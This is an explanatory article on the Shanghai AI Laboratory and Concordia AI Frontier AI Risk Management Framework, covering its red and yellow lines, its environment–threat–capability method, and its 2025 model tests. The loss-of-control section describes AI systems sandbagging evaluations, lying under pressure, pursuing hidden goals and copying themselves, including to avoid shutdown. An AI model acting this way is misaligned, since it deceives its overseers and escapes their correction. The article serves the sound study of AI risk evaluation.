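# The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI Frontier AI Risk Management Framework: its red lines and yellow lines

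## The two organisations and how the framework came about

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a set of guidelines for the companies and laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, published Framework 1.0 in July 2025 and Framework 2.0 in July 2026. The framework's red lines are outcomes that the two organisations treat as unacceptable. Its yellow lines are early warning signs, and a developer whose model shows one should strengthen its safety measures before the model gets close to a red line. The framework places a model in a green, yellow or red zone according to where it stands against these lines, and the zone determines how the developer may continue to build and release it.

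The framework is voluntary. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, presents it as a guideline for developers and as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. That claim depends on the word "severe", because TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, had already issued an official AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The TC260 framework covers everyday harms, such as biased or false output, as well as more serious ones.

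### Who wrote it

Shanghai AI Laboratory has close ties to the state at national and city level. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists it among the "state-backed labs" that founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. In July 2024, the laboratory's governance arm and several city government bureaus set up a Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, according to *AI Safety in China #17*. Zhou Bowen, the director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is also affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

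The laboratory builds models as well as judging them. Zhou announced the framework at the 2025 conference as part of SafeWork, a programme that also includes SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model the laboratory trained itself. The laboratory therefore has a conflict of interest, because it writes the limits, runs the tests and owns models to which the limits would apply. This conflict had little opportunity to affect the first round of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers eighteen models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none from the laboratory. Readers therefore have no results from that round for the laboratory's own models.

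Concordia AI does advisory work, convenes meetings, publishes research on AI safety in China and evaluates other organisations' models, but trains no frontier models itself. Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor's profile for a Singapore government conference. He has held roles at both Chinese and Western institutions. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he is a policy affiliate, says he sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, advises the World AI Conference and was previously a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. It also lists Concordia AI's offices as Beijing and Singapore.

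Concordia AI describes itself as independent. It also publishes the English-language newsletter through which many foreign readers follow Chinese AI safety, so a good part of what they read about the framework comes from one of the two organisations that wrote it.

### Terms that the framework relies on

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Concordia AI's reports on China use the term as the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain did. The summit's hosts wrote of "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks, and the summit also covered narrow systems in dangerous fields. The models that qualify change quickly. Testers in July 2025 counted DeepSeek-R1 as a frontier model, but newer models have since overtaken it.

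A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a developer might refuse to release any model that adds more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, used as a stand-in for risk. The same developer might hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a known virus. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a capability threshold as a point where specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Capability thresholds are easier to work with because a developer can test an ability before release, while nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a probability. The developer must still judge how likely the ability is to lead to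 harm and how severe that harm would be.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If a new model only repeats laboratory instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even if the instructions look alarming. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a model can write working attack code and the provider's filters block most requests for it, the residual risk comes from the requests they miss. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk. For example, a model with no safeguards may add almost nothing to the danger if an equally capable model without safeguards is already in circulation.

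### Where the two colours came from

The practice of tying safety measures to warning signs in a model began with American companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, dates it to late 2023 in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). At that time, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework, and METR wrote a primer on the approach. In a responsible scaling policy, a company essentially promises that if its models gain a certain dangerous ability, it will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

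Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and that only three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies. The signatories agreed to test their models for severe risks, put mitigations in place, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that now trades as Z.AI, was one of the signatories.

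Tse called for a more collective approach at the ministers' session of the same summit, in remarks that Concordia AI published in full. He argued that because the future course of AI was so uncertain and the stakes so high, the precautionary principle should apply and countries should agree on red lines, which he described as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community". He wanted concrete red lines, an international network that tests continuously for "early warning indicators", and response protocols that take effect when a model crosses a threshold. For the red lines themselves, he pointed to five that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on at a recent dialogue in Beijing. He also wanted an international scientific report on AI safety to extend its coverage of dangerous science beyond biology to include chemistry.

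Tse's three requests already outlined the later framework's red lines, early warnings and prescribed responses, but they did not include yellow lines. Zhou suggested setting yellow warning lines as well as red ones in July 2024, when he first presented his "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference. He also took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at the conference, a year before the joint framework appeared. Zhou did not necessarily take the idea from Tse, since both men drew on the Beijing dialogue.

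Zhou and three colleagues developed the proposal in a position paper dated 24 December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They describe a diagram with an AI system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical one. If both improve at the same rate, development follows a line at 45 degrees. They accept some deviation but write that in practice safety has fallen far behind, and they call the result "crippled AI". The "law" is therefore a rule to aim for rather than an observed regularity. They give no unit for either axis, so nobody could use the diagram to check whether a particular model lies on the line.

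The coloured lines bring the principle closer to something a developer could apply. Yang and colleagues place the red lines at the lower right of the diagram, where systems are very capable and poorly secured, and reserve them for dangers that could lead to irreversible catastrophe. They take the list from the Beijing scientists:

- autonomous replication or improvement
- power-seeking
- help with developing weapons
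- cyberattacks
- deception

The yellow line comes before that region and marks where a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. Models need only basic testing until they cross it, after which they need stricter assurance and safety protocols.

Yang and colleagues say they are building on Western practice. They want the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing schemes, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. They also call for scientific consensus on where the warning thresholds should lie, which a company does not need when it writes its own policy. Their yellow line is still a capability threshold. Seven months later, in the tests that accompanied Framework 1.0, Chen and colleagues treated yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios, which take into account the setting and source of the threat as well as the model's capabilities.

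In a speech at the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng singled out the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking, according to Concordia AI. Huo heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body. His praise gave the framework's red and yellow lines no legal force.

### The documents from 2025 to 2026

Framework 1.0 came out around the World AI Conference of 26 to 28 July 2025, under the project name SafeWork-F1. Its companion technical report, by Chen and colleagues, went online on 22 July, and a revised version followed four days later. Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to both documents. The framework still sets out the lines and the procedure, and the technical report still applies them to actual models. No model tested in the first round crossed a red line.

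Version 1.5 followed on 15 February 2026. It is a new edition of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), not of the framework itself, which went straight from 1.0 to 2.0. On the laboratory's project site, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes 1.5 as an "incremental update" with more recent models and benchmarks.

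The two organisations revised the rules in July 2026 with Framework 2.0. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues from Concordia AI and Z.AI, with no co-authors from Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adopts the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 and examines what has to change when a developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw its model.

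Z.AI, under its old name Zhipu AI, was one of the Seoul signatories that still had no published safety framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companion only partly fills that gap, because it is general guidance for everyone who releases open weights, not a policy that sets limits for Z.AI itself.

### The six stages

Both versions of the framework and the open-weight companion follow the same six stages:

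1. In risk identification, the developer looks for the ways in which a model could cause severe harm and describes them.
2. In setting risk thresholds, it fixes the red lines that no model may cross and the yellow lines that give warning of them.
3. In risk analysis, it tests and studies the model before development, before release and after release, to find out whether the model has reached a yellow line.
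4. In risk evaluation, it uses those findings to place the model in the green, yellow or red zone and decides whether and how to go ahead.
5. In risk mitigation, it applies the safeguards that the zone calls for and works to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
6. In risk governance, it sets up internal oversight, and opens its decisions to outside scrutiny, so that the other five stages actually take place.

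Most of this is ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the traditional process as identifying, analysing and mitigating risks, a sequence that safety engineers in other industries would recognise. A developer that follows the stages sets thresholds before analysis, so it commits to a limit before it sees its own test results and has less room to move the limit afterwards. Analysis and evaluation are separate steps, so someone must judge what a test score means for the people who might use the model, and for those it might harm, before the model is placed in a zone. The process then starts again, since Tse and colleagues want developers to use what they learn from monitoring a released model when they build the next one.

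## How a line is drawn: environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI introduced E-T-C analysis in Framework 1.0 as a method for deciding where a line lies. The analyst asks where people will use the model (deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (threat source), and what the model must be able to do for that harm to happen (enabling capability).

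### Working back from the harm

The analyst begins with an outcome that society should not accept, which becomes the red line, and then lists the scenarios that could lead to it. In the July 2025 technical report, Chen and colleagues describe these scenarios as specific combinations of environment, threat source and capability.

Suppose the outcome is a long failure of hospital computer systems across a whole region. In one scenario, a criminal gang gives a coding agent access to the internet, and the agent finds a flaw in the hospitals' software and writes a program that exploits it. In another, the hospitals' own AI agent, which has administrator rights, deletes the wrong files by mistake. Both scenarios lead to the same red line, but the accident doesn't require a model that can hack, only one that can act unsupervised inside the hospitals' network, so a developer who tested only for hacking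 ability would not detect this risk.

The last step is to find the bottleneck capability in each scenario. Tse and colleagues define it in the open-weight companion as the capability "whose presence or absence most directly determines" whether the harmful outcome can occur. The gang can read manuals and rent servers without help, so a model that does those things changes little. If nobody in the gang can write the exploit, that ability is the bottleneck, and the developer should test for it.

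The tests that Chen and colleagues chose fit this logic. In one cyber test, a model must analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit on its own. In one biology test, they measure whether a model can find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol, because they think such help could significantly lower the technical barriers to building a complex weapon.

The bottleneck depends on the threat source as well as the model. A gang of skilled programmers can already write exploits but may lack the time to attack a hundred hospitals at once. In that case, the bottleneck is the model's ability to work unattended at scale, which a test of exploit-writing would not measure.

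American developers also work backwards from harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling, which AI developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security, as mapping the pathways from a model to severe outcomes. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the company's method "outcomes-led" and sets thresholds by how far its models facilitate the threat scenarios. The E-T-C analysis adds a fixed set of headings, so an analyst who has considered only a model's capabilities can see that the environment and threat source still need to be filled in.

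### The three dimensions

Tse and colleagues define the deployment environment as the operational context and constraints in which people use a model. Their examples include the field of use, the regulations that apply, the kinds of users, the infrastructure the model depends on and the oversight available. They note that a change of environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. Because the developer of an open-weight model cannot control this environment, the companion recommends lower capability thresholds for such models.

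The threat source is whatever could trigger the harm. Tse and colleagues list malicious users, human error, failures in connecting a model to other systems, biases in training data and misalignment of the model. The analysis can therefore cover a model that schemes against its developers as well as a criminal who misuses one.

For human threat sources, the companion distinguishes four levels of skill and resources:

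- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting round safeguards
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, which can retrain it fully and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power match those of a model developer

These levels interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. An analyst who considers only what an ordinary user could do alone will therefore underestimate the danger.

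Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a scenario possible "when the model is deployed without additional safeguards". Scientific reasoning, coding and planning are the companion's examples of intended abilities, and others may emerge from scale or training. The definition seems to require testing the bare model, but Tse and colleagues also allow a developer to assess a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. An evaluator could then count the same monitor twice, lowering the model's capability rating because the monitor blocks dangerous requests and its environment rating because the monitor is present.

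### Indicators and scenarios

The term "yellow line" has two meanings in these documents. Tse and colleagues use it for "early-warning indicators". Chen and colleagues do the same in their abstract, but in their introduction they use it for "concrete threat scenarios" that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. An indicator is something an evaluator can observe, such as a test score, whereas a scenario is a course of events.

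Suppose a model passes the exploit-writing test. If the yellow line is an indicator with a pass mark, the model has crossed it. If the line is a scenario, the evaluator must still ask whether a gang could get hold of the model, whether the provider would notice, and whether the hospitals' software has the relevant flaws. The evaluator also cannot wait for the scenario to happen, because the warning would then come after the attack. The most workable reading is that a model crosses a yellow line once it makes the scenario feasible, and that test scores are evidence of feasibility.

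Chen and colleagues appear to have read the line this way for biological and chemical risks. They could not rule out that most of the models had reached the yellow zone, but wrote that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling and in-depth assessment. They had the models' scores but no account of who would use the models and under what conditions.

On the scenario reading, a model can cross a yellow line without a red-line outcome following, because a yellow-line scenario might contribute to that outcome but need not. A model is sure to cross a yellow line before a catastrophe only if the analyst listed every scenario that could cause it. An analyst who listed the gang but forgot the hospitals' own agent would have no warning of the accident. If a model has crossed no yellow line, the evaluator has found none of the listed scenarios feasible, but an unlisted one could still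 cause a catastrophe.

A red line is a harmful outcome in the world, but Tse and colleagues write of a model crossing one and want its release suspended when it does. This rule can prevent harm only if "crossing" means that releasing the model would make the outcome too likely. Deciding whether a model has crossed a red line therefore requires a judgement of probability, even where the red line's wording describes only the harm.

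### Societal resilience as a fourth dimension

Chen and colleagues credit Framework 1.0 with three dimensions. The open-weight companion has four, because Tse and colleagues add societal resilience, which they define as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They give three examples:

- public education that helps people to recognise misinformation
- stronger cybersecurity, which shifts the balance from attackers to defenders
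- mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous organism

It is unclear whether the fourth dimension, resilience, dates from Framework 2.0 or from the companion. Tse and colleagues present the four dimensions as the companion's way of setting a margin of safety for open-weight models, and they cite Framework 2.0 for the lines themselves but not for resilience. If only the companion includes resilience, a developer would judge a closed model on three dimensions and an open one on four. That would be hard to justify, because a bank that catches fraudulent transfers protects its customers whichever kind of model the fraudster used.

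Under the companion's rule, a threshold is crossed when environment, threat source and capability "together outpace what R can absorb", where R stands for resilience. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience is how much of that danger a society can take before it becomes unacceptable. The same capability can therefore be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, or above it this year and below it in two years.

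Releasing a model can also change how resilient society is. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can help defenders, who may adapt a model to local needs and respond faster without relying on a central provider. The effect on overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access and models improve.

### A worked example: telephone fraud

Fraud is a good case for the method because capability tests have already failed to settle how risky it is. Chen and colleagues tested whether several AI agents working together would use impersonation and other deception to take money or sensitive information from targets. They did not assign this risk to a zone, arguing that nobody can assess it from the relationship between model capability and risk alone.

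In a simpler example with invented numbers, a country considers it unacceptable for households to lose more than $50 million a year to AI phone scams. In the scenario, the AI pretends to be a relative in trouble and asks for an urgent transfer. The threat source is an organised group that already has lists of phone numbers and bank accounts to receive the money. The enabling capabilities include imitating a voice, speaking the victim's language and answering doubts. The bottleneck is keeping up a convincing live conversation, because until now the group has needed a person for every call.

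Capability stays fixed throughout. One call in 500 persuades the victim to send money, $2,000 on average, so the average call brings in $4 before anyone intervenes.

In an environment where the group has to use a hosted service that closes suspicious accounts, it makes one million calls a year and persuades victims to send $4 million. If it instead runs an unmonitored copy of the same model on its own computers, it makes 50 million calls, and victims agree to send $200 million.

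Resilience can vary too. In a well-prepared country, banks delay unusual transfers and families know the trick, so 90% of the money is either never sent or recovered. Victims there can agree to $500 million in transfers before losses reach $50 million. In a poorly prepared country, the same defences save only 10% of the money, so losses reach $50 million after about $56 million in agreed transfers.

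| Deployment environment | Well-prepared country (absorbs $500 million) | Poorly prepared country (absorbs $56 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service: $4 million in agreed transfers | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Unmonitored copy: $200 million in agreed transfers | Not crossed | Crossed |

The model is equally persuasive in all four cases, but it crosses the threshold in only one. The poorly prepared country could get back below the threshold by improving its banks' defences. A provider could do the same by offering the model only through a monitored service, as long as the group had no other copy.

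The example also shows why Tse and colleagues advise an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. A rule against unmonitored copies would block the model in the well-prepared country, where losses would be $20 million. A rule against release in poorly prepared countries would block the monitored service, which would cost households there less than $4 million. Separate tests can also pass a dangerous model, because risks that are moderate on each dimension can multiply into a serious one.

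Resilience does not protect a country indefinitely. If a later model persuaded three times as many people, the unmonitored copy would generate $600 million in agreed transfers and cross the threshold in the well-prepared country too. The word "outpace" in the companion's rule fits because a verdict holds only until capabilities or defences change.

### Realism and its price

The method's main advantage is that it reflects how harm happens. A pure capability threshold would give one answer for all four cases in the table, either too strict for three of them or too lax for the fourth. The E-T-C analysis can also show a change in risk when the model has not changed, for instance when a company connects an existing model to its payment system. And it gives evaluators a reason to withhold a verdict when a test score cannot support one, as Chen and colleagues did with fraud.

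So far, the framework's method reflects real-world conditions more fully than its published results do. The summary of the 2025 tests gives a single risk zone for each experiment except the fraud test, and it has no separate entries for the deployment environment, the threat source or the society that would receive the model. Readers can see how the models performed, but not which assumptions about the world were used to turn their scores into a colour.

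Drawing lines this way makes them less precise. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the dimensions and no scale for measuring any of them. In the fraud example, the unmonitored copy crosses the threshold if a country's defences save less than 75% of the money. Two evaluators who agree on everything about the model would disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold if one estimated that share at 70% and the other at 80%. Real evaluators would also have to estimate the number of calls and the persuasion rate.

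Other frameworks also leave a good deal to judgement. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that developers often don't state why they chose a threshold or how test results translate into severity and likelihood. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* requires extra safeguards when a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and two evaluators could easily disagree about "substantially". Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, avoid some of this judgement by starting from a defined risk tolerance. The $50 million limit serves as the risk tolerance in the fraud example, and the table could not include verdicts without it.

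Resilience is probably the hardest of the four dimensions to measure, and the one a developer knows least about. A developer can test its own model, but it has no special knowledge of how quickly banks in another country freeze a transfer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on societal resilience that lists monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents as research priorities, so a developer is unlikely to find an existing resilience score for a country. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to assume that society can cope, and outsiders will find that assumption harder to check than a test result.

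Verdicts are hardest to compare between countries. Evaluators in Shanghai and London could get the same score from the same test on the same model and correctly reach different verdicts because their societies differ. This complicates the internationally agreed red lines that Tse asked for at the Seoul summit. Governments could still agree that an outcome is unacceptable, but that agreement would not show that a given capability is too dangerous everywhere.

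The companion also doesn't specify whose resilience counts when a model reaches many countries at once. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society at the time of release", but anyone can download an open-weight model, and a fraudster in one country can telephone victims in another. If developers base the limit on the least prepared country, few capable models would pass, but if they use an average, they accept that some countries will suffer more harm than they can absorb. Evaluators could make their verdicts much easier to compare by publishing the environment, threat source and level of resilience they assumed. Others could then substitute their own country's figures and see whether the verdict changes.

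## What the red and yellow lines say in each area of risk

The framework sorts severe risks into four types, according to what sets off the harm. AI45Lab defines them as follows:

- Misuse risks arise when malicious outsiders deliberately exploit a model's abilities.
- Loss of control risks arise when one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
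- Accident risks arise from operating mistakes or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off many others.
- Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI, when the technology fits badly with existing social, economic and institutional arrangements.

The red lines in Framework 2.0 appear to cover only misuse and loss of control. Tse and colleagues name five areas that have red lines, all of which they say could threaten public safety and national security: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first four are forms of misuse.

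The companion adopts these lines but does not repeat their wording, which is in Framework 2.0. Chen and colleagues describe the threats in more detail because they had to define each one before testing models under Framework 1.0. Their definitions show what the laboratory looked for in a model, but the official text of the lines may be stricter or narrower.

### How the list of areas changed

When Framework 1.0 came out, Concordia AI wrote that the framework's red lines and early warning indicators covered seven areas. The list of areas for Framework 2.0 is shorter.

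| Framework 1.0, according to Concordia AI | Framework 2.0, according to Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Biological and chemical risks | Biological risks, and separately chemical safety risks |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation |
| Uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development; strategic deception and scheming; self-replication | Loss of control |
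| Collusion | Not named |

Chemistry now has its own entry, but Tse and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, not in their main list. The new name for persuasion is narrower than the old one because it covers only large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation.

Framework 1.0 already had loss of control as one of its four types of risk, so merging three areas into it is a smaller change than it looks. Collusion, in which several AI agents work together to cause harm, no longer appears.

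Some of these differences may not be changes to the framework. Concordia AI's newsletter lists the same seven areas that Chen and colleagues tested, in the same order as their abstract, so its list may come from the tests. The lines could also have changed in areas that kept their names. For example, the red line for cyber offence could have become stricter.

### Cyber offence

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could make cyberattacks worse. In the first, which they call uplift, a person carries out the attack with the model's help. This help makes existing attackers more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt attacks they couldn't manage before. In the second, autonomy, the model carries out the whole attack, from scouting the target to reaching the final goal, so one person could run many attacks at once.

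They then describe three settings for such attacks:

- a criminal operation that hides behind anonymous hosting and combines public information with data bought from commercial brokers
- a network of more than fifty hijacked machines in different places, which launches synchronised attacks through known vulnerabilities
- a secret state operation that works from isolated servers and uses vulnerabilities nobody else knows about

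The attackers range from people who want to hit more targets at a lower cost to state-sponsored groups that strike several strategic targets at once. These descriptions are scenarios in the sense of the previous section, so they are closer to yellow lines than to red ones. A red line would rule out the sort of harm the scenarios lead to, such as a breach of a well-defended system or simultaneous strikes on strategic targets. The descriptions set no minimum for the damage, the number of victims or the length of an outage. The figure of fifty machines describes the attacker's equipment and isn't a limit.

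These attackers are held back by different gaps in capability. In their test for uplift, Chen and colleagues assume a "semi-knowledgeable" attacker who targets known vulnerabilities. A model that does badly on this test might still be useful to a state team, which has its own experts and needs other kinds of help.

The uplift test consists of forty capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles from professional competitions. In each, the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle. Most of the puzzles the models solved had taken people less than eleven minutes. The best model solved a quarter of the forty and still counted as below the yellow line.

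Speed in competitions is a useful measure of skill, but it can understate the danger. Suppose a model needs an hour to solve a puzzle that the best human team solved in ten minutes. The model looks worse than the team, but an attacker can run a thousand copies of it overnight and can't hire a thousand such teams.

The test for autonomy is the exploit-writing test from the previous section. Chen and colleagues wanted it to include the defences a real attacker would meet. They argue that evaluations of single steps without defenders measure "toy attacks" and can therefore misjudge how dangerous a model is.

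They also found that models posed almost no risk on the puzzles until their overall capability score passed about 0.4, and that the risk rose clearly once the score passed 0.8. These figures wouldn't work as fixed yellow and red lines, because a model's score depends on which other models are tested. For each benchmark, the researchers gave the weakest model a score of 0 and the strongest a score of 1, placed the others in between, and then averaged the results. If the raw marks on a benchmark run from 0 to 50, a model with 20 marks gets 0.4. If someone then adds a new model with 100 marks, the older model's score falls to 0.2, which would put it below the limit even though it is no safer than before.

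### Biological threats

The biological tests are based on a scenario in which a person or group wants to build a complex biological weapon but lacks the technical skill. Chen and colleagues test the model on practical help with faulty laboratory protocols, and on hazardous knowledge and the ability to reason with it. In the second test, they also measure how often the model refuses inappropriate requests for such information.

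The second test therefore combines a capability with a safeguard. A model that has extensive knowledge of dangerous organisms but refuses to share it is as harmless as a model without that knowledge, as long as the refusals hold. If someone trains the refusals away, which is possible with an open-weight model, only the first model becomes dangerous. Evaluators would need to report knowledge and refusal separately for readers to tell the two models apart.

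The definitions do not specify how skilled the attackers already are, which matters a great deal in biology. A trained microbiologist can probably spot a faulty protocol without a model, so a model's answer that adds almost nothing for an expert could be decisive for a beginner. An evaluator thinking of beginners would set the yellow line at a much lower level of model ability than one thinking of experts.

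The definitions also don't specify how many people would have to be at risk. Chen and colleagues describe the required severity only in general terms that apply to every area. They chose risks that could seriously threaten public health, national security or the stability of society, because such risks can escalate quickly and cause severe harm on an unprecedented scale. A developer could not tell whether a weapon that would kill fifty people crosses the line, or only one that could start an epidemic.

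### Chemical threats

The chemical test assesses knowledge, reasoning and refusal as the biological one does, but it doesn't cover laboratory protocols. The 2025 results therefore provide less evidence about whether a model could help with practical work in chemistry than in biology.

Framework 2.0 gives chemistry its own line, and there are good reasons to do so. A pathogen can spread from person to person, so a small release may cause a very large outbreak. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so its harm depends much more on how much an attacker can make and release. The bottleneck capabilities and the plausible number of victims therefore differ, and a joint line would be wrong for at least one of the two risks. The separate line also fits Tse's request at the Seoul summit for more scientific attention to chemical risks.

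Tse and colleagues use a broad label, "chemical safety risks". It could cover an explosion at a badly run factory as well as a deliberate attack, although the 2025 test was about hazardous information that a user might ask for. If Framework 2.0 uses the label in the wider sense, including accidents, a company that sells a model for running chemical plants would have to consider the line even if its model refuses every question about weapons.

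The five areas do not include radiological or nuclear weapons, though Chinese experts have raised them. At the 2025 World AI Conference, for example, Yu Xiaohui warned of AI misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises on policy and helps set technical standards, according to Concordia AI's account of the speech.

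### Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation

Chen and colleagues define this risk as a model causing significant shifts in the opinions of people or other models through dialogue. They add that it matters most when the influence is hidden or unfair, and that it often goes against the target's interests. But their definition requires none of this, so a significant shift in opinion is enough to show "successful persuasion and manipulation".

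A model that persuades a smoker to quit by citing accurate statistics would therefore meet the definition, and so would one that lies to a pensioner about an investment. Both change someone's mind by a large amount. The wording in Framework 2.0 could separate these cases better, because only the lie is harmful manipulation. That wording also requires persuasion to be large-scale, so the smoker would matter only as one of many people the model persuades.

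Scale is difficult to test for because, as in the fraud example, it depends on how many people the model reaches. A laboratory can measure how much one conversation changes one person's views. To judge whether the model threatens society, the evaluator also has to estimate whether those changes last and whether other influences cancel them out.

The definition also doesn't specify how large a shift must be to count as "significant." The natural baseline is what the target thought before the conversation. Measuring the shift from that baseline shows whether the model is persuasive, but assessing marginal risk requires comparing the model with a human canvasser or an advertisement.

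Most models in the first round were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The danger may already be widespread, or the yellow line may be set at a level that any fluent model reaches. The broad definition makes the second explanation at least plausible, and if it is right, the line does little to help developers identify the models that need stronger safeguards. The results are also uncertain because the tests used models as targets, and a model's readiness to give way in an argument is weak evidence of how a stubborn human voter would react.

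### Loss of control

Loss of control can be passive or active, according to AI45Lab. In the passive form, people gradually give up oversight. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control. Chen and colleagues tested for this type of risk in three areas, with four definitions between them:

- Dishonesty under pressure means that a model makes statements that contradict its own internal beliefs, with the explicit or implicit intent that a person will accept them as true.
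- Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do, often to avoid further oversight.
- Uncontrolled AI research and development means that a model appears to pursue the goal its developers set while secretly working towards a different one.
- Self-replication means that an AI agent sets up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision.

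Sandbagging differs from the other three because it can make the test results for every other line in the framework unreliable. Evaluators place a model below the yellow line for biology because it did poorly on a biology test. If the model held back, its score doesn't show how much it could help an attacker. A developer who finds evidence of sandbagging should stop trusting low scores in every area, not just loss of control.

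The definition of uncontrolled AI research is strange because it describes hidden goals rather than research. A model could greatly speed up the development of its successors while openly doing exactly what its developers asked, and the developers might still lose the ability to follow what was happening. At the 2025 conference, Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist who had briefed China's top leaders that April, gave a similar warning. According to Concordia AI, he said that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could exceed what people can predict and control. A test for hidden goals would not detect this danger if the model had no hidden goals.

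Yang and colleagues listed autonomous replication as a red line in 2024. In the 2025 tests, some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and none reached the red zone. The ability to make a copy under test conditions thus seems to count as an early warning rather than a red line. The unacceptable outcome is presumably a copy that people cannot find or shut down. This is more lenient than banning the ability itself, but it fits the idea that a red line is an outcome in the world.

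AI45Lab lists both capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) under self-replication. If a model copies itself only when a user tells it to, the problem is misuse, and the developer can deal with it by restricting who gives the instructions. Restricting users will not help if the model copies itself to avoid being switched off. This distinction mattered in practice by July 2025, when scientists from China and abroad, including some from Shanghai AI Laboratory, signed the Shanghai Consensus statement. They wrote that some existing systems already show both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control.

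All four definitions are about the active form of loss of control. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans, then large ones, and then changes to its own rules, until no employee understands how the bank decides. The bank has lost control in the passive sense, but none of the four definitions fits because the system has not lied, copied itself or hidden a goal. Zheng also raised this problem in his speech when he warned that hurried deployment would probably weaken human oversight.

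These definitions compare a model with the people meant to supervise it, whereas the cyber tests compare it with skilled competitors. The required severity comes from AI45Lab's general description, in which there is no clear path to regaining control. An expensive harm that people can reverse within a day would not meet that description. The definitions again set no numerical threshold, such as how many machines must be affected or for how long.

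### Risks that have no line of their own

The five areas that have red lines don't include accidents or systemic risks. The omission of accidents predates Framework 2.0. Chen and colleagues note that their seven test areas span three of the framework's four types of risk, and accidents are the type left out. Neither their introduction nor AI45Lab's list of risks gives a reason.

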